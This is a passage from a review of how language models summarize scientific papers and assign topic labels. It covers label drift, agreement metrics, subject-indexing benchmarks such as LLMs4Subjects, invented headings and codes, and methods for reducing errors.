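| Evgin and colleagues | Mostly similarity and readability | Published lay summaries and readability formulas | Abstracts |
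| Evgin and colleagues | Faithfulness | An unspecified source text | Depends on the metric and model |
| Di Bernardo and Cheeseman | Number of findings | None | Full text |
| Di Bernardo and Cheeseman | Preference | An LLM judge | Neither |

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test in which strong 2026 models summarize the same papers from both the abstract and the full text, and someone checks both sets of summaries against the full papers. Sci-Surf's evaluation checked 1,000 digests against the full papers, but the models had written every digest from the full text.

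Al Kalbani and colleagues tested some of the newest models, again with full articles only. The tools had to judge how important the Spanish plume was to each of the 102 articles, and whether the article used the term for a stream of air, the wider weather pattern or both. For each meaning, the tools were right 64% to 75% of the time about whether an article used it. Even with the full text, then, strong models can misread how a paper uses a term. The tools would probably have done worse with only abstracts, since most of the articles mention the plume only in passing, but the study didn't test this.

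A better test would have the same model summarize each paper twice, once from the abstract and once from the full text, with the same length limit. Otherwise the summary from the full text might contain more errors simply because it was longer. Evaluators would check every claim against the full paper and draw their list of key points from it, including harms, null results and limitations. They would report faithfulness and coverage separately, and ask readers which summary they prefer only after showing them the errors and omissions.

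Using the full text instead of the abstract would very likely improve coverage of limitations, provided the prompt asked for them. Abstracts rarely include limitations, so a model given only the abstract would usually have none to report. The effect on faithfulness is harder to predict. A model with the full text has less need to guess at missing details, but it also has many more numbers, groups and outcomes that it could mix up.

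## How topic labels are generated and why they drift

Topic labels need more consistent wording than summaries do, because using two accurate labels for one subject, such as "shift work" and "night work", can make searches miss related papers and distort topic counts. This inconsistency is a form of label drift, a change in the wording, breadth or meaning of labels across papers, runs or model versions when the kind of paper being labelled has not changed. How much labels drift depends partly on how the model produces them.

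### Labeling each paper separately

The simplest way to generate topic labels is to send the model one paper at a time and ask for the paper's topics. The prompt contains nothing about the other papers, so the model has no record of the label it gave to a similar one.

In *Large Language Models Offer an Alternative to the Traditional Approach*, Mu, Dong and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, both long out of date, to generate topic labels. The prompt asked for up to three topics per text, each with fewer than three words. One test set consisted of tweets about reasons for avoiding COVID-19 vaccines, already sorted by people into ten main categories. Each model returned about 2,500 topics for these tweets, and 60% of them were unique, including "side-effect", "Side Effect", "vaccine side effect" and "fear of side effects". Sending 20 texts per prompt was slightly cheaper and gave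 similar results.

OpenAlex's freely written keywords are a current, large-scale example. An earlier version chose each work's keywords from preset lists of ten per topic and had just over 26,000 keywords in total. OpenAlex now has about 1.9 million. Science did not become 70 times more varied in that time, so the change of method must explain most of the growth.

### Grouping papers first

In the second procedure, software sorts the papers into groups, usually by citations or similar wording, and the model only names the groups.

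*An open approach for classifying research publications*, by van Eck and Waltman, probably describes the largest published example of AI-generated topic labels. They used 1.7 billion citation links to group 71 million publications from 2000 to 2023 into 4,521 small research areas. They then gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the titles of the 250 most cited publications in each area, and it wrote a label of up to three words, a longer one of up to eight, ten keywords and a short summary. Labeling all the areas cost less than $50. OpenAlex used this classification as the foundation for its topics. The model's labels for the 20 broadest areas were unsatisfactory. These areas average more than three million publications each, so 250 titles may not have been representative.

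Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, gave the model more varied information. They used titles and abstracts to sort 15,000 papers from each of four fields into roughly 100 groups per field. For each group, a program picked out 12 terms that were common in that group but rare in the others, the three most frequent journals, and the titles of three highly cited papers. An OpenAI model wrote a label from these details. The program then had the model replace any label that was too long, duplicated another, or was so vague that it fitted a different group better.

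The same procedure works for small collections. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) sorted papers into 15 topics with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), an older statistical method for finding words that tend to occur together. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then suggested a name for each topic from its top words.

If the model renames a group from "Shift work" to "Night work", the group still contains the same papers. But a group's label can depend on the other groups. In Murray and colleagues' system, the program rejects both labels if two groups get the same one, so a group can get a new label even though its own papers haven't changed.

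### Drafting a list, then assigning papers to it

A third procedure has the model write its own list of topics from a sample and then use that list for the whole collection. The best-known version is TopicGPT, which Pham, Hoyle and colleagues (2023), in *TopicGPT*, tested on Wikipedia articles and summaries of US congressional bills. It works in four steps:

1. A person writes two example topics, each with a name and a one-sentence description.
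2. GPT-4 reads a random sample of about 1,000 documents one by one. For each document, it either picks a topic already on the list or adds a new one.
3. A program finds pairs of topics with similar meanings, and GPT-4 merges those that are near duplicates. The program also drops topics that rarely came up.
4. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, assigns each remaining document to a topic on the list and quotes a passage to support its choice.

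The separate assignment step is useful because a model's output is limited in length. *LLM as Attention-Informed NTM and Topic Modeling as long-input Generation* (2025) explains that a model given a whole collection at once can't list every topic with all of its documents.

Researchers still use this procedure. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a study of online advice, had six models read posts one at a time and either reuse a topic or propose a new one. They produced 930 raw labels, which Claude Sonnet 4 merged into 70. Four models then assigned each post one to three of the merged labels. Newer systems for scientific papers also revise the list as they go. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Taxonomy Generation for Scientific Papers via LLM-Guided Multi-Aspect Clustering* (2025) describes one such system, TaxoAdapt, which expands its topics as it analyzes papers one by one.

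OpenAlex now combines two of the procedures. It built its list of topics by grouping papers, but since October 2026 it has assigned papers to those topics by their text alone. OpenAlex used Claude Opus 5.5 to choose topics for 2 million works, then used these to train a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to classify the rest from title, abstract and source name.

### Comparing two sets of labels

Older methods such as LDA describe a topic with a list of words, and researchers can score how well the words fit together. *Investigating Notable Metadata Practices in PyPI Libraries* (2026) points out that these scores don't apply when an LLM writes the topic name directly. One alternative is to label the same papers again and compare the results.

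Suppose a model labels five papers twice, in runs 1 and 2. Run 3 is there for contrast.

| Paper | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melatonin for night-shift nurses | Shift work | Night work | Shift work |
| Naps for night-shift drivers | Shift work | Night work | Insomnia |
| Bright light after long flights | Jet lag | Travel fatigue | Jet lag |
| Melatonin after long flights | Jet lag | Travel fatigue | Jet lag |
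| Therapy for poor sleepers | Insomnia | Insomnia | Insomnia |

The simplest measure is how far the two sets of labels overlap:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{labels that appear in both runs}}{\text{all distinct labels in the two runs}}$$

Runs 1 and 2 group the papers identically, but their labels look very unstable because the runs share only "Insomnia" out of five distinct labels, an overlap of 1/5, or 0.2. Agreement between groupings, regardless of their names, can be measured as the share of paper pairs that both runs put together or both keep apart. Five papers make ten pairs, and runs 1 and 2 agree on all ten. Anyone who noticed that "Night work" had replaced "Shift work" could correct the counts by renaming a label.

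Run 3 has the opposite problem. It uses the same three labels as run 1, so the overlap is a perfect 1. But the paper on drivers has moved, which cuts the count for "Shift work" from two to one and doubles the count for "Insomnia". The runs now disagree on two of the ten pairs, so their agreement is 0.8. Random groupings would also agree on many pairs, since most papers are apart in any grouping. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this:

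$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

With groups of these sizes, chance alone would give an agreement of 0.68. The index is therefore (0.8 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375 for runs 1 and 3, and 1 for runs 1 and 2.

It also helps to track the number of distinct labels as the collection grows. If labeling is stable, the number should level off once the main subjects have names. In Pham and colleagues' tests, few lasting new topics appeared after about 600 documents. A number that keeps rising usually means the model is rewording old topics, though it could also mean the field is producing new ones.

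None of these measures shows whether the labels are correct, since a model that labeled every paper "Medicine" would be perfectly stable. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) makes a similar point about LDA and proposes a measure that combines consistency between runs with accuracy on simulated data, where the true topics are known.

### Why labels drift

The number of papers labeled "shift work" in a collection can change for several reasons, even if the papers stay the same.

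When a model labels papers one at a time, it can split a subject between synonyms. If it labels 25 papers "shift work" and another 15 "night work", the subject appears to have 25 papers instead of 40. Synonyms do less harm when the model names whole groups. In *Mapping of Subjective Accounts into Interpreted Clusters (MOSAIC)* (2025), a study of what people experience under flickering light, repeated attempts to name the same group could give "Imagery" or "Visuals", but the theme stayed the same.

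Labels of uneven breadth also cause papers to be undercounted. If ten of the 40 papers get "occupational health" and another five get "night-shift nurses", only 25 remain under "shift work". The ten under "occupational health" are also mixed with papers on noise or back pain. GPT-3.5 often gave the vaccine tweets labels such as "Vaccine", which applied to the whole collection. *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (2025) found a similar problem in specialized collections, where the models' topics were too generic for users to learn much about the documents. Human supervision helped but took more work.

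In a later study, *Addressing Topic Granularity and Hallucination in Large Language Models for Topic Modelling*, Mu, Bai and colleagues (2024) tried to control the breadth of topic labels by giving models example topics. The examples reduced GPT-3.5's distinct labels from 2,426 to 1,838 for 1,000 summaries of congressional bills, but made almost no difference for 1,000 newsgroup posts (3,058 and 3,026). The prompt allowed only three topics per post, so nearly every label was new. The researchers then trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on labels with the near duplicates replaced. It used 192 distinct labels for the bills and 433 for the posts, and its labels were also closer in meaning to the ones people had assigned.

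The order of the papers matters when the model builds a list of labels as it reads. If a paper on shift work comes early, the model may add "shift work" to the list and can reuse it for later papers. If a paper on sleep disorders comes first, the model may file all 40 papers under "sleep disorders", leaving a count of zero for "shift work". Pham and colleagues tested reordering and other changes on the congressional bills. The last column shows the adjusted Rand index between each run and the original run.

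| What changed | Topics on the list | Agreement with the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79 | 0.92 |
| Different sample of bills | 73 | 0.61 |
| Same sample in a different order | 118 | 0.63 |
| Three more example topics | 123 | 0.59 |
| Prompts written for Wikipedia articles | 147 | 0.63 |

Shuffling the sample alone increased the number of topics by half. Pham and colleagues call the assignments highly stable because most of these scores are better than LDA's average of 0.55 between its own runs. Agreement with human labels also changed little in most of the tests, so several different lists may be about equally good. But for someone counting papers per topic, 0.63 is a large drop from 0.92, and counts from a list of 79 topics aren't comparable with counts from a list of 118. Even repeating the run with nothing changed didn't produce an exact match at temperature 0.

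*The Order Effect* (2025) found that the order of the input in a prompt could change answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so a topic's position on a list might affect how often a model picks it.

Some changes to the prompt affect labels more than others. Murray and colleagues compared the labels that different prompts produced for the same groups of papers, scoring their similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical. Removing an instruction to act as a librarian made little difference (0.97). Giving the model only the titles of highly cited papers had the largest effect (0.92), partly because those papers were often untypical of their group. Van Eck and Waltman also used only titles, but they used 250 per group instead of three, so unusual papers should matter less. Murray and colleagues don't report how similar two unrelated labels would be, so it is hard to judge how big a drop to 0.92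 is. The groups were fixed, so these changes did not affect the number of papers in each.

A prompt can lead a model to report a topic that isn't in the text. Mu and colleagues gave models 100 sports articles, asked for topics related to COVID-19, and told them to say so if there were none. Llama 2 13B still returned COVID-19 topics for 68% of the articles and Mistral 7B for 13%, while GPT-3.5 did so for none. The average rate across all four models tested and two unrelated subjects, COVID-19 and vehicles, was 18%, and it fell to 8% when the prompt included example topics. A model that did the same when asked about shift work would overcount the papers on it. The test is artificial and the models are from 2023, so the rates are only of historical interest.

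A new model version can change the labels even if the prompt stays the same. In TopicGPT's drafting step, GPT-4 produced 79 topics for the bills, while GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 151 and Mistral 7B produced 1,418. Murray and colleagues found smaller differences when models only had to name existing groups. GPT-3.5's labels had an average similarity of about 0.95 to GPT-4o's.

When OpenAlex switched to a new classifier in October 2026, it kept the topics' names and descriptions but reassigned the works. In its test on random works, the new classifier's main topic matched the choice of two AI judges 81.7% of the time, while the old one's matched 24.8% of the time, so at least 57% of the works in the test changed topic. By the same reasoning, at least 46% moved to a different field, such as from chemistry to medicine. Comparing label names would show no change, as in run 3 of the five-paper example.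 Someone who counted papers on a topic in September and again in November could easily mistake the effect of the new classifier for a trend. OpenAlex offers the old assignments as a download for reproducing earlier figures.

Some label changes are deliberate. NIH, the main US funder of medical research, explains on a support page that experts edit the AI-written labels in its analytics tool and that it reevaluates the labels as new records arrive. This probably improves the labels, but a user who saved last year's labels may no longer find them.

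Merging is meant to combine synonyms, but it can also widen a label. If a model merges "shift work" (40 papers) with "jet lag" (25 papers) and keeps the name "shift work", the count for that label rises to 65. TopicGPT's merging and pruning step cut the 79 topics for the bills to 24. Agreement with the human categories stayed about the same, and the share of topics that annotators judged too broad or too narrow fell from 65% to 28%. However, "Culture", a category with only 23 of the 32,661 bills, disappeared. Rare subjects, including most new ones, are most at risk in this step.

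### How stable recent models are

The most detailed recent test used customer feedback instead of papers. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave eight models the same 100 records and asked them for the main reasons customers gave feedback, their biggest problems and their most wanted features. Each model answered each question ten times. The researchers matched themes with similar names and calculated what they call theme churn:

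$$\text{churn} = 1 - \frac{2 \times \text{matched themes}}{\text{themes in one run} + \text{themes in the other}}$$

A churn of 0 means that every theme had a match, and 1 means that none did. The last column below shows the average difference in the reported number of records for themes that matched.

| Model | Theme churn | Difference in counts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.62 | 12% |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.66 | 15% |
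| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.67 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.71 | 8% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.72 | 25% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.82 | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.85 | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.88 | 13% |

Even with the most consistent model, only about 38% of the themes in one run had a match in another. Some of the mismatch may be rewording. In a second round with Claude Fable 5, churn was 0.36 when the researchers counted loosely similar names as matches, 0.55 with their usual rule and 0.81 with a strict one. In the five-paper example, churn between runs 1 and 2 would be 0.67 if only identical names matched, and 0 if "Shift work" matched "Night work" and "Jet lag" matched "Travel fatigue".

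Asking only for the top themes probably increased churn too. If the fifth and sixth most common reasons for feedback are nearly tied, small differences between runs can drop either one from the list. A model that labels every paper would not have that problem. Still, a third of the themes failed to match under the loosest rule, which is a lot for a model released in 2026.

Fable's churn rose with more data, from 0.55 with 100 records to 0.62 with 1,000 and 0.73 with 5,000, though the last figure comes from only nine valid answers. Bagal and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 analyze 1,000 records in ten batches and then combine the results. Overall churn was higher than when the model read everything at once (0.84 compared with 0.77), but lower on one of the three questions. The prompt in both cases included instructions to use standard names and set clear boundaries between themes, but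 these weren't enough to make the labels stable. An agent that looked up stored themes and labels had a much lower churn of 0.10.

Grouping items first also seems to make results more consistent. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) compared methods for building lists of categories in software engineering, running each five times. Results varied less with CLIMB, which groups items by numerical similarity and needs fewer LLM calls.

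A topic can keep the same number of papers even when many of the papers in it change. *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling* (2025) first grouped 1,519 papers, used an LLM to derive 16 topics from the groups, and then classified the papers again under those topics. "Electronic Innovations" had 110 papers both before and after, but only 73% of the original papers remained, and about 30 had been replaced by others. Among the other topics, "Tissue Engineering" grew from 203 papers to 256, and "Catalysis and Energy Storage" shrank from 181 to 123.

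### The case for open vocabularies

A fixed list of labels would prevent much of this drift, but it has no label for a subject newer than the list. The classification behind OpenAlex's topics covers publications only up to 2023, and OpenAlex kept the same 4,516 topics when it changed classifiers in October 2026. Papers on a subject that emerged in 2025 therefore go under the nearest existing topic, where they look like growth in an older subject.

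Rebuilding the topic list from citations would help only after a delay, because papers on a new subject need time to cite one another. Van Eck and Waltman also set a minimum of 1,000 publications for even their smallest areas. A model that can write any label can name a new subject from its first paper if the title or abstract describes it clearly.

Some systems try to combine the two approaches. *SCALE* (2026) keeps OpenAlex's four levels and uses LLMs and clustering to add a fifth level of finer concepts below the topics. A new subject can then get its own label without changing the counts at the broader levels. OpenAlex's keywords can also cover new subjects, but only after at least 100 works share a keyword.

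Drift may be worst for new subjects, where an open vocabulary is most useful, because researchers often haven't settled on a name for them. If a new subject's first 150 papers are split evenly between three names that nobody has merged, each name has only 50 papers, too few for it to become an OpenAlex keyword.

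## How accurate topic labels are, and whether more text helps

A topic label can be wrong even when the algorithm gives the same label on every run. *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* (Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier version of MEDLINE's indexing algorithm gave the heading "Copper" to an article on chronic urticaria, a skin condition. This was probably because the article abbreviated the condition as CU, and Cu is the chemical symbol for copper. The algorithm followed fixed rules, so it would presumably have repeated the mistake on every run, and a test for label drift would have missed it.

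### Scoring labels against experts' choices

To measure correctness, researchers usually compare a system's labels with the terms that librarians or expert indexers chose for the same work. Many systems return a ranked list with the likeliest term first, and the score covers only the first $k$ terms:

$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{\text{correct terms among the first } k}{k}$$

$$\text{recall at } k = \frac{\text{correct terms among the first } k}{\text{all correct terms}}$$

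Suppose a librarian gives the made-up nurse study the terms "Melatonin", "Shift work" and "Nurses", and a system suggests "Melatonin", "Sleep", "Shift work", "Insomnia" and "Hormones". Two of the five suggestions match the librarian's terms, so precision at 5 is 0.4 (2/5) and recall at 5 is 0.67 (2/3). Even a perfect system could reach a precision of only 0.6, because at most three of its five suggestions could be correct.

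Longer lists of labels tend to raise recall and lower precision. *A Hybrid Framework for Subject Analysis* (Liu, Thomale and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on assigning Library of Congress Subject Headings, the main subject vocabulary of US libraries, to 2,100 books from their titles and abstracts. GPT-4 suggested about 8 headings per book, with a recall of 0.59 and a precision of 0.20. DeepSeek-R1 suggested about 13, with a recall of 0.69 and a precision of 0.14.

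Choosing terms takes judgment. In the nurse example, "Sleep" counts as an error, although many librarians would accept it. *Better Recommendations* (Tang and Jiang, 2025) states that a Library of Congress heading should represent at least a fifth of a work's content and that catalogers generally pick no more than three or four headings. Two careful catalogers could easily disagree about whether a topic makes up a fifth of a book.

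This disagreement limits the score a model can reach. If two indexers each choose four terms for a paper and have three in common, scoring one against the other gives a precision and recall of 0.75. A model that reproduced the first indexer's choices exactly would also get 0.75 against the second. When a test set combines the work of many indexers, a model can't predict whose habits apply to each paper, so it can't get a perfect score.

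Labels from authors are an even weaker standard, so a model that disagrees with one may be right. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment in ETD Subject Classification* (2025) compared models' labels with human ones for more than 9,000 theses and describes the subject labels that authors choose as often inconsistent or too broad.

### The LLMs4Subjects competition

*SemEval-2025 Task 5* (D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest tests of LLM subject tagging, a competition that used the catalog of TIB, Germany's national library for science and technology. Teams received the title and abstract of each record, in English or German, and had to suggest terms from the GND, the subject vocabulary of German-speaking libraries. The full version had 204,739 possible terms, and a smaller version covering only the library's core technical subjects had 79,427.

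The data consisted of 123,589 records that librarians had indexed. Most were books, and about 1% of the records in the original download were articles, so the results apply only indirectly to papers. Most systems had higher recall on articles than on theses, which is mildly encouraging for papers.

Fourteen teams submitted results. D'Souza and colleagues scored the results against the catalog, then had TIB's subject specialists review each system's top 20 suggestions for 122 records. The table shows the scores for the first five suggestions from the four leading teams.

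| Team | Main method | Catalog: precision | Catalog: recall | Librarians: precision | Librarians: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annif | Conventional classifiers, with an LLM to translate records and write extra training examples | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| DUTIR831 | A large LLM with further training on the library's data | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| DNB-AI | Several LLMs write keywords, and software finds the nearest official terms | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
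| RUC Team | Reuse of terms from similar records | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

In D'Souza and colleagues' comparison, Annif had the highest average recall on the full vocabulary, over lists of 5 to 50 terms. RUC Team won on the smaller vocabulary. The librarians preferred DNB-AI, whose models had no extra training and were given only 8 to 12 examples in the prompt. D'Souza and colleagues consider it still debatable whether LLMs do this task better than older methods. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

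Precision roughly doubled when librarians judged the suggestions, because they accepted many terms that the catalog lacked. Recall fell because those terms were added to the list of correct answers. DNB-AI's scores imply roughly three correct terms per record in the catalog and eight after the review. These figures are estimates, partly because the librarians reviewed a small sample. They may also have accepted terms they wouldn't have thought of themselves. Still, a precision of 0.25 against a catalog doesn't mean that three quarters of the labels are wrong.

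The librarians also had a middle category for terms that were technically correct but irrelevant. Counting these as correct raises DNB-AI's precision for its first five suggestions from 0.53 to 0.74, so about a quarter were still wrong.

### Terms and codes that don't exist

A model that writes a label freely, one token at a time, may produce a term that isn't in the vocabulary. Chow, Kao and Li (2024), in *An Experiment with the Use of ChatGPT for LCSH Subject Assignment*, asked GPT-3.5 for Library of Congress headings for 30 theses, based on their titles and abstracts. The headings were fully valid for only seven theses. (Liu, Thomale and colleagues cite this result as 23.3% valid headings, but it is a share of theses.)

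Many of the invalid headings were sensible descriptions. "Laser annealing" isn't an official heading, but someone might well search for it. "Zooarchaeology" is in the vocabulary only as a variant of "Animal remains (Archaeology)". "Group counseling for men" fitted one thesis better than any official heading, since the closest ones were for children, girls and teenagers.

Dobreski and Hastings (2025), in *AI Chatbots and Subject Cataloging*, gave 50 textbook exercises on the same headings to free chatbots available in May 2024. Of the headings ChatGPT suggested, 63% were valid, compared with 52% for Copilot and 48% for Gemini. The chatbots also assigned real labels to the wrong subjects. Copilot gave a book on bush walking the Dewey number for hazardous materials and explained that the terrain and camping fuels could make the activity dangerous.

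These tests are now mainly of historical interest, and newer models may invent terms only rarely when the task is simple. In *Large Language Models Can Extract Metadata for Annotation of Human Neuroimaging Publications*, older models occasionally made up psychiatric diagnoses that resembled entries on the official list, but GPT-4o did not.

Models still make mistakes with numeric codes. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 label phrases in hospital discharge summaries with codes from SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary for health records. When the models worked from memory, 11% to 19% of their codes did not exist, depending on the model and the set-up. The paper also reports rates of up to 55%, but these count each distinct code once, however often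 the model used it. Topic labels in words are probably easier, since a model can get a heading right but a digit of its code wrong.

Born and colleagues nearly eliminated the problem by having software retrieve five candidate codes for each phrase and asking the model to choose one. GPT-5.2 then produced no nonexistent codes, and each Claude model produced one. The effect on accuracy is less clear. Opus's F1 score fell from 0.61 to 0.23, but its score on a measure based on overlap between the labeled passages rose from 0.09 to 0.15.

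An LLM can easily give a code that exists but is wrong for the phrase. When Born and colleagues told Opus which phrases to label and had it recall the codes from memory, only 52% of the existing codes it gave were correct. The researchers work for a company that sells a competing system, and they used its software to help make the reference labels, so their accuracy figures for the LLMs may be too low. The counts of nonexistent codes are more reliable because anyone with the official list can check them.

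Library headings, too, can be valid without being correct. Liu, Thomale and colleagues replaced every nonexistent heading that Llama 3.1 8B suggested with the official heading closest in meaning. Recall rose from 0.43 to 0.52, so many of the invented headings must have been close to a correct one. Precision rose only from 0.08 to 0.09, partly because the model suggested about 15 headings per book.

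### How good OpenAlex's topics are

OpenAlex picks topics from a fixed list, so it can't assign one that doesn't exist, but it can still assign the wrong topic, and the topic itself can be poorly named. OpenAlex built on a classification by van Eck and Waltman, who originally described each research area with five characteristic terms. Because users often wanted a single name, van Eck and Waltman had an LLM write one from paper titles. *When AI Classifies* (2026) instead reports that a GPT model received the titles and abstracts of the 100 most representative papers. Van Eck and Waltman were describing their own work, but OpenAlex may have renamed the topics later.

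Murray and colleagues found that a model given a basic prompt and summary information about a group of papers can write labels that closely resemble those written by experts. That result doesn't show whether OpenAlex puts the right papers under each label.

The assignments are harder to evaluate because the score depends heavily on the standard. OpenAlex compared the classifier it introduced in October 2026 with the previous one:

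| Standard | Level | Previous classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of AI judges | Topic | 24.8% | 81.7% |
| Choices of AI judges | Field | 44.0% | 89.6% |
| Category that authors chose on arXiv | Field | 75% | 83% |

OpenAlex acknowledges that the comparison with AI judges favors the new classifier, because it measures how well a topic fits the text, while the previous classifier also used citations. The new classifier was trained on labels by Claude Opus 5.5, so it may also tend to choose some of the same topics as the judges. The arXiv comparison is more independent, and it shows an improvement of only 8 percentage points. But it covers a narrower range of subjects and tests only the broad field, not how often the specific topic is right.

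In an older evaluation, the previous classifier's first choice of topic was correct 53% of the time, according to *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (2024). This is more than twice the 24.8% in the newer test. The "correct" topics in the older evaluation probably came from citation clusters, which the classifier was designed to reproduce.

Even a reasonable main topic can leave out part of what a paper is about. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, gives the example of an article on regulating animal cruelty in China that had no labels related to law. The review suggests this is common in legal research, because the classifier picks up the activity a law regulates but misses the law itself. The example predates the new classifier.

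### Labels for the main subject

An expert can usually identify a paper's main subject from its title and abstract. Amar-Zifkin and colleagues had librarians read MEDLINE records from early 2023 and write down the main concepts before seeing the headings an algorithm had assigned. The headings covered the main concepts in only 53% of the 711 records, and in 43% they missed at least one significant concept.

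The algorithm used only titles and abstracts, but the librarians found the concepts it had missed in those same titles and abstracts, so full text wouldn't necessarily have helped. The librarians did exclude some records that had too little information, such as one with no abstract and the title "Blue as an Orange". The National Library of Medicine replaced the algorithm in 2024.

Having an abstract probably matters much more for topic labeling than adding the full text. About 10% of works in OpenAlex have no topic, mostly because they lack an abstract and their title is too short or vague. In the older evaluation, the previous classifier was 53% accurate on average and 72% accurate for works with complete information. That information also included the journal name and citations, so the difference can't all be attributed to the abstract, and works with complete records may be easier to classify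 anyway.

Full text can make main-subject labels worse, because a paper mentions many subjects it isn't about. In the Spanish plume study by Al Kalbani and colleagues, three current AI tools had the full articles and still classified many passing mentions as substantial.

The design of LLMs4Subjects gives a reason to expect full text to help somewhat. TIB's librarians could consult the whole work when they chose terms, but the competing systems received only the title and abstract. Some of the terms the systems missed may therefore have been impossible to infer from their input, though D'Souza and colleagues don't report how many.

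### Selected sentences or the whole paper

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Efficient Scientific Full Text Classification*, tested whether models label papers better from the full text or from a few selected sentences. They used 436 papers on invasive species. For each paper, experts had already rated the species' effect on native wildlife on a five-level scale from minimal to massive, or marked the data as insufficient. This rating depends on the study's findings, so it is harder to assign than a topic such as "invasive species".

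The researchers trained PubMedBERT, a small classifier for biomedical text, on the expert ratings. It processed each full paper in chunks and averaged the results. They also prompted Llama 3.1 8B with the full paper and the official category definitions. They then repeated the task with both models, using only 15 sentences per paper, chosen in various ways. The table shows the share of papers each model classified correctly.

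| Input | PubMedBERT | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole paper | 45% | 37% |
| 15 random sentences | 45% | 34% |
| 15 sentences resembling the experts' evidence | 54% | 24% |
| 15 sentences resembling those that most affected PubMedBERT's ratings | 46% | 44% |

PubMedBERT did about as well with random sentences as with the whole paper, so it evidently made little use of the extra text. It did considerably better with sentences selected because they resembled the experts' evidence. Part of that gain may come from the name of the species, which was given to the program that selected the sentences but not to the classifier. The program could therefore drop sentences about other species in the same paper.

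The same selection made Llama's labels less accurate, because it then chose the milder categories too rarely. Brinner and Zarrieß think that a concentrated list of harmful effects made the species seem more harmful than the full paper did. A service that sends a model only the most relevant passages could introduce a similar bias.

The test set was small. Llama's scores are consistent with a total of 59 papers, which would make its improvement from 37% to 44% a difference of four papers. Both models are also far weaker than current commercial ones, which may handle whole papers better. Brinner and Zarrieß didn't test abstracts alone, so their results don't show whether an abstract would have been enough.

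### Labels for methods, data and limitations

Labels such as "randomized trial", "open data" or "small sample" describe how researchers did a study or how far to trust it, and an abstract may not contain this information. The evidence supports treating these labels differently from main-subject labels, but it is stronger for some of these labels than for others.

The case for using more than the title and abstract is strongest for labels about data access. In EpiLens, a study of epidemiology papers, labels based on titles and abstracts were far less accurate for data access than for geography, and adding text from the body helped data access labels most. This is one study in one field, but unlike the other tests here, it compares different kinds of labels for the same papers.

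The evidence is less direct for methods. MEDLINE's rules require headings for the species, sex and age group studied, and Amar-Zifkin and colleagues cite research showing that the methods section often contains these details. A model without that section may guess. In a pilot test for *Using LLM-generated tools to extract information about reporting statistical software*, researchers gave four free chatbots the ID numbers of five articles and asked which statistical software each study had used. All four named software for a literature review that had used none. The chatbots may not have opened the articles, so the test shows what can happen when information is missing but doesn't measure how much full text would help.

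More text should help a model label a paper's limitations. The 2013 survey of biomedical papers found that few abstracts acknowledge limitations, although most discussion sections do. A model given only the abstract can sometimes infer a weakness, such as a small sample, but it usually can't label the limitations the authors reported.

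## Ways to reduce errors and catch those that remain

A service should check how much of a paper's text it has before running the model, because a model can't report limitations from a discussion section it never received. Simple software can do some of this checking, for example by counting the words extracted from a PDF and looking for a discussion heading. If the text is incomplete, the service can look for another copy, mark the summary as based on the abstract, or decline to write one.

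### Declining when the text is missing or insufficient

The model should also be allowed to leave a single point unanswered, because a strict format, such as a table column headed "Number of dropouts", makes the model more likely to supply a number that isn't in the text. It helps to offer two answers, "not reported in the paper" and "not in the text supplied". If the model has only the abstract of the made-up nurse study, the second answer is the correct one, because the abstract doesn't show whether the full paper reports dropouts.

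*Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) recommends "I don't know" fallbacks along with retrieved sources, self-checking and human review. It cites case studies in which this combination cut fabricated references to near zero, but doesn't test the fallback by itself. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman's gene descriptions are better evidence for the fallback, because their system always declined when it received no papers.

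Allowing a model to decline to write a description helps only if it detects that the information it needs is missing. The same system often still wrote a description when it was given papers about the wrong gene. For single papers, software can catch many such mix-ups by comparing the title in the extracted text with the title the user requested.

### Extracting the evidence before writing

In a two-stage design such as Affinage's, one model lists the findings in the source and a second writes the summary from that list without seeing the source. For the nurse study, an entry might read "60 night-shift nurses; melatonin versus placebo; fell asleep 12 minutes sooner". Keeping the number, the group and the comparison together should make the second model less likely to attach the 12 minutes to the wrong group. A person can also check the short list. But a finding that the first model misses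 can't appear in the summary, and an error in the list will probably carry over into it.

*AstroMLab 5* (Ting, Accomazzi and colleagues, 2025) summarized 408,590 astrophysics papers in stages. It split each paper into chunks of about 10,000 characters, had a model condense the chunks in order, and then had the result rearranged under fixed headings. The team chose this process in late 2023 because models given a whole paper at once often left out details, especially about methods.

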